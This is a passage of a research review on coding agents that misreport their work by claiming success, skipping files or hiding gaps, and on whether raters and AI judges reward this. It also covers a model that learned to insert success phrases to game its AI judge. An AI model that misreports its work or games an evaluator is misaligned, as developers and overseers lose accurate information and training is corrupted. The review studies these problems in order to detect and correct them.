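Developers need different remedies for the two causes. Telling raters to value candor may reduce their dislike of doubt, but it won't help them recognize a false claim of success. Test results or a full log would, if raters have time to read them. If raters could see that the underlying work was identical and still preferred unhedged reports to hedged ones, they would be reacting to the wording.

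## What coding agents report and how the reports are received

Developers who give a task to a coding agent often see little of the work except the agent's report, so they are in much the same position as a rater who can't fully check an answer. In one sample of real coding sessions, more than a third of these reports contained a claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. Developers were often annoyed when they found out. Some AI judges give credit for false claims of success, but there is hardly any evidence on whether human raters do.

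### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. To measure how common misreporting was, they picked 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They removed messages that weren't reports of work or that they couldn't classify, which left 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier actions and their results, and another verified the comparison. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

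A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. In one case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, but the claim would have gone beyond the evidence even if there had been no error. The 37% figure is therefore not a rate of false statements or lies. Most individual claims were faithful. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for their automatic detector of unfaithful claims imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful.

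They drew a separate set of cases to find out what goes wrong. Starting from 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, they kept the cases in which a developer challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the problem. They were able to classify 339 claims from 258 cases. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. Another 13.3% misdescribed something the agent had observed, such as a count or a test result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work to the wrong place or version. (Some claims fell into more than one category.)

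This method finds only errors that a developer noticed and the agent admitted. Developers have more reason to protest when an agent calls broken software finished than when it understates what it achieved, so 69.3% may be too high an estimate of the share of errors that overstate success.

One case shows how a report can mislead even when nearly all the work behind it is real. An agent was working on a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) that conflicted with other changes to the code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The developer then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent investigated and tried uploading again under the branch name it expected, which had no effect on the pull request.

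The agent eventually found the cause. The pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, but the agent had pushed to a branch in the main repository. It pushed the merged work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request had updated and could merge cleanly. The agent seems to have been mistaken about where the work had gone. Checking the pull request before reporting would have helped the developer more than adding "I think" to "Done".

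Resolving such problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). Yang and colleagues had a language model label the emotion in developers' messages and then reviewed the labels. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of 849 messages from the challenged cases, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages drawn at random from other sessions. In the challenged cases, the rate was about 74% for messages that first raised the problem and 30.71% for the rest.

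Some of this dissatisfaction must come from the failed work itself. A developer whose software is still broken may be annoyed even if the agent says so honestly, and the comparison messages came from sessions that weren't matched for failure. Isolating the effect of the false report would require a comparison with similar failures that agents reported accurately.

These developers had also found the problem by the time they complained, but a rater comparing two reports may not find it. Suppose one report on the pull request reads "Done, all 225 tests pass" and the other reads "I've pushed the merged branch but haven't confirmed that the pull request updated." A rater who never opens the pull request has good reason to think the first agent did better. So the same overclaim could win a comparison and later anger the person who relied on it, as the model of raters with partial information predicts.

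### Overclaims in controlled tests

Several 2026 benchmarks test agents' reports in settings where researchers can establish exactly what each agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within the models' context windows, so the agents could have read everything. The standard for coverage was lenient, since a file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

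Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews they claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% they didn't mention the gap, and in about a fifth they admitted it. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

Models differed in how they misled. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it claimed a complete review 59% of the time and otherwise admitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim only 10% of the time, but left the gap unmentioned 66% of the time. A benchmark that counted only explicit falsehoods would rank Grok-4.6 as far more honest, although its readers learned about the gap less often. Each of the two models ran in its own company's software, so training alone may not explain the differences.

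In another experiment, the agent could not finish the task. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because a test program had crashed or an attachment was missing. They varied the instructions for the reply and had people annotate all 3,600 responses.

| Instructions for the reply | Falsely claimed success | Useful |
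|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Pressure from the user accounts for much of the 22.8%. In some prompts, the user demanded a choice that the model had no evidence to make, and in others the user asked it to conceal the failure. In the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, the forced-choice prompts led to false claims in 85% of replies under the basic instructions. These prompts made up a fifth of the tasks but produced about three fifths of those models' false claims. With neutral prompts, the rate was already near zero.

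The annotators who judged usefulness knew what evidence was missing. In each row of the table, the rates of useful replies and false claims add up to nearly 100%, which suggests that the annotators almost never counted a false claim as useful. But they followed a fixed rubric, so this doesn't show which reply an ordinary rater would prefer.

Reports that admit some failure seem more likely to be accurate. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new agents or improve existing ones, then checked the final reports against the builders' own records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. All nine claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. This is partly because a report that claims less leaves less to contradict. Still, training that discouraged such admissions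 would deprive developers of some of the most reliable reports they receive.

The measured rate of misreporting depends heavily on what researchers compare a report with. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 406 of 23,247 agent-written pull requests (1.7%) had descriptions that matched the code changes poorly. The rate for GitHub Copilot was 8.7%. But a description can match the code and still overclaim. In the case of the misdirected push, the agent did merge the changes but sent them to the wrong place.

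Agents also sometimes understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end each message with a tag for the stage the task had reached, and compared the tags with its actual state. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 chose the right tag 74–100% of the time in the middle of a task, but 48–64% of the time once it was complete. Every wrong tag on a completed task was for an earlier stage.

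Part of this may be a misunderstanding, since some tasks ended with the agent handing the customer over to a human, and an agent might reasonably hesitate to call that "completed". Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which training teaches models to claim success whenever they can. A fixed tag also differs from the written summaries that raters or AI judges compare, so a model could be cautious when choosing a tag but still overstate its success in a summary.

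### How recipients judge failed work

People who receive an agent's report often have to judge the work before they can see its effects. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *PersonaCUABench* with agents that ordered food, sent emails and did other jobs on copies of real websites. A language model played the user and rated its satisfaction and judged whether the task was done, first when it received the report and again after learning what had changed on the site.

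Among 800 tasks of this kind that an automatic check scored as failures, the simulated users judged 56% to be done when the agent delivered its work, and 27% to be done after they saw the changes. Not all of these were real failures. In some, the user had asked the agent to stop and let them review a draft, and the check counted the unsent message as a failure.

Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at 205 runs in which the agent scored worse than it had on the original wording of the task and had not stopped at the user's request. Average satisfaction was 3.47 out of 5 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it did not. Simulated users also judged 55% of the misreported tasks and 41% of the others to be done.

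We would expect this if overclaims please recipients who haven't checked. But the runs differed in more than their reports. An agent that came close to finishing may have been more likely both to claim success and to satisfy the user for good reasons. The ratings also came from a language model, so they can't establish how people would react. Li and colleagues say that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback from real users.

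Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced agent users scenarios of failed delegation, based on a classification that includes agents misrepresenting what they did. Participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Those who had never experienced a particular failure rated it as harder to notice than those who had. If these impressions are right, a rater who seldom uses agents would be a poor judge of their reports. However, the study measured how noticeable participants thought the failures were, not whether they could spot them.

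### AI judges and claims of success

Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluators may reinforce overclaiming, and cite two findings in support. Both concern AI judges, not human raters.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzes customer-service agents on a benchmark that records whether each request went through. Of 1,730 failed tasks, 616 ended with a false claim of success and 753 with an honest response, such as an admission of inability or a transfer to a human. The rest ended ambiguously. Advani then had AI judges read a sample of transcripts and estimate whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave honest failures a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than transcripts with confident claims of completion.

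Much of that gap is reasonable. A message like "I'm unable to apply that override" is good evidence that the task failed, and a judge deciding whether it succeeded should take it into account. The judges' mistake was to believe the false claims, so the gap doesn't show that they disliked admissions. Using these verdicts as a training reward would still cause harm, because agents would score higher for a false claim than for an honest account of the same failure.

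The closing language can't explain the whole gap either. Advani also tested the judges on transcripts without the closing message, and on transcripts without anything the agent had written, which left only the user's requests and the tool output. In every version, when an honest failure and a false success were picked at random, the honest failure still got the higher failure score 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge and the version. Judges who saw none of the agent's words can't have been responding to confident wording. The two groups of transcripts must have differed in other ways too, perhaps because a transfer to a human also leaves a trace in the tool output.

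A smaller test in the same study is more informative because it holds the work fixed. Advani rewrote only the closing messages of honest failures, in the style of a confident completion. This reversed the judgement in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both the AI judges and simple text classifiers. Wording alone can therefore make failed work pass as successful. Advani calls the test preliminary, and the study's AI judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current models.

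Advani also found that false claims were much rarer when the customer could check the result. They made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the state independently. Only one set of tasks allowed the customer to check, so Advani doesn't claim that checking caused the difference.

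The finding about assurances of success comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that predicts what a computer environment would return after an action such as a terminal command. During reinforcement learning, an AI judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. It also learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

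Its developers responded in three ways:

- They based a tenth of the reward on programs that checked predictions exactly and couldn't be swayed by praise.
- They had the judge use exact matching wherever the correct output was fixed, so added praise earned nothing there.
- They passed only the final prediction to the judge and kept the model's reasoning out of its view.

This is better evidence than Advani's transcripts that a judge's preferences can shape a model's behavior, because the phrases appeared while the model was training against that judge. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives no figures for how often the phrases appeared or how much they raised the scores. The model was also predicting tool output, not reporting on its own work, so the finding applies to coding agents' reports only by analogy.

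AI judges don't always reward boasting. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the same persuasive text, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Good instructions also help AI judges find unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and records and asked whether it could find any such claims, it flagged 60% of them. With a checking procedure based on their categories of error, it flagged 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations used as correct answers may share some of the detector's errors, so the true figure could be lower.

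A detector like this could provide a training signal that favors accurate reports. But Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, much as the Qwen model learned to exploit its judge.

### What developers' own documents add

AI companies know about the problem and measure it. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tested risks and behavior, lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors in coding. They also report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that one card warns that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it gives part of the work to) without verifying them. These passages describe the models' behavior without attributing it to human raters.

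Smyth and colleagues cite some research on causes. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, including in cases where models put completing a task ahead of honesty. But a grader can be a test program, an AI judge or a person. If it is a program that checks only whether the code works, a model might learn to finish tasks by any means even if nobody ever preferred a false report.

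A reward of that kind also doesn't correct false reports. If an agent earns 1 point when its code passes the tests and 0 when it doesn't, an agent whose code fails gets 0 whether it admits the failure or claims success. Training then favors neither report, so any existing tendency to overclaim can survive. Yang and colleagues mention a related hypothesis from Tang and colleagues, that current rewards favor correct code and replies that sound complete, but say it still needs testing.

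Some overclaims may also be ordinary mistakes. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had passed its tests and completed a push, and it found the error only when the developer objected. This explanation works less well for the file reviews, in which agents claimed to have read files they had never opened, though an agent might lose track of which files it had read.

### The experiment that would settle it

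Frequent overclaims do not show that human raters caused them. To establish that, an experimenter would have to show raters different reports of the same work and record which they preferred. No such experiment with human raters appears to have been published, although a recent one would be easy to miss.

Yang and colleagues propose a suitable design for evaluating agents, which keeps the records of the work fixed and compares an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. An evaluator should give all three the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. The design includes the over-hedged report because a rule that only penalizes false claims would encourage agents to say as little as possible. In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only prepared the code. A faithful correction would keep the other six on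 the list and flag the unfinished one. Withdrawing the whole list would also avoid a false claim, but the developer would lose useful information.

The same design could work with human raters, and another of Yang and colleagues' cases offers good material. A developer had a plugin that hung on startup. The agent rebuilt it, tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, and said that it should start normally. When the developer tried it, it still hung. Three reports of this work might read as follows:

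| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| Overstated | The plugin is fixed and will start normally. |
| Faithful | The plugin starts in a test with a stand-in client. I haven't tested it in the real program. |
| Over-hedged | I made some changes that might help, but I can't be sure whether the plugin works. |

Half the raters would see only the reports, and the other half would also see the test output and the developer's failed attempt. Comparing the two groups would show whether raters chose the overstated report because they believed it.

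The over-hedged report is less useful for measuring a bias against hedging because it adds doubt and also omits the test result, so raters could reject it just for giving them less information. A fourth version would solve this by giving the same facts as the faithful report with needless hedges, such as "I think the plugin starts in a test with a stand-in client." A separate set of reports would have to cover a failure that the agent knew about, because "I haven't tested it" expresses a gap in the evidence rather than admitting a failure, as "It still hangs" does.

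The closest existing studies each lack part of this design. Advani rewrote closing messages while keeping the work fixed, but used AI models and classifiers as judges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* studied people. Hedges on an AI worker's wrong moves lowered participants' estimates of the worker's confidence by 50 points and their estimates that the move was correct by 17. But participants were deciding whether to accept a move rather than choosing the better of two reports, and a hedge on a wrong move helped them.

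Nahar and colleagues measured something closer to preference when they asked people how satisfied they were with wrong answers and with admissions of inability. They found a smaller gap in satisfaction between correct and wrong answers among people with a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for a definite answer. Such people might be especially receptive to a coding agent that reports "Done." However, the questions in the study were factual, and an admission of inability came with no completed work for participants to value.

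The missing experiment wouldn't need to be large. If raters preferred one version 60% of the time, about 190 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual significance level. Detecting a 55/45 split, about the size of the penalty for hedging in older preference data, would take about 780 comparisons. Most of the effort would go into preparing realistic reports and giving raters enough time to read the records.
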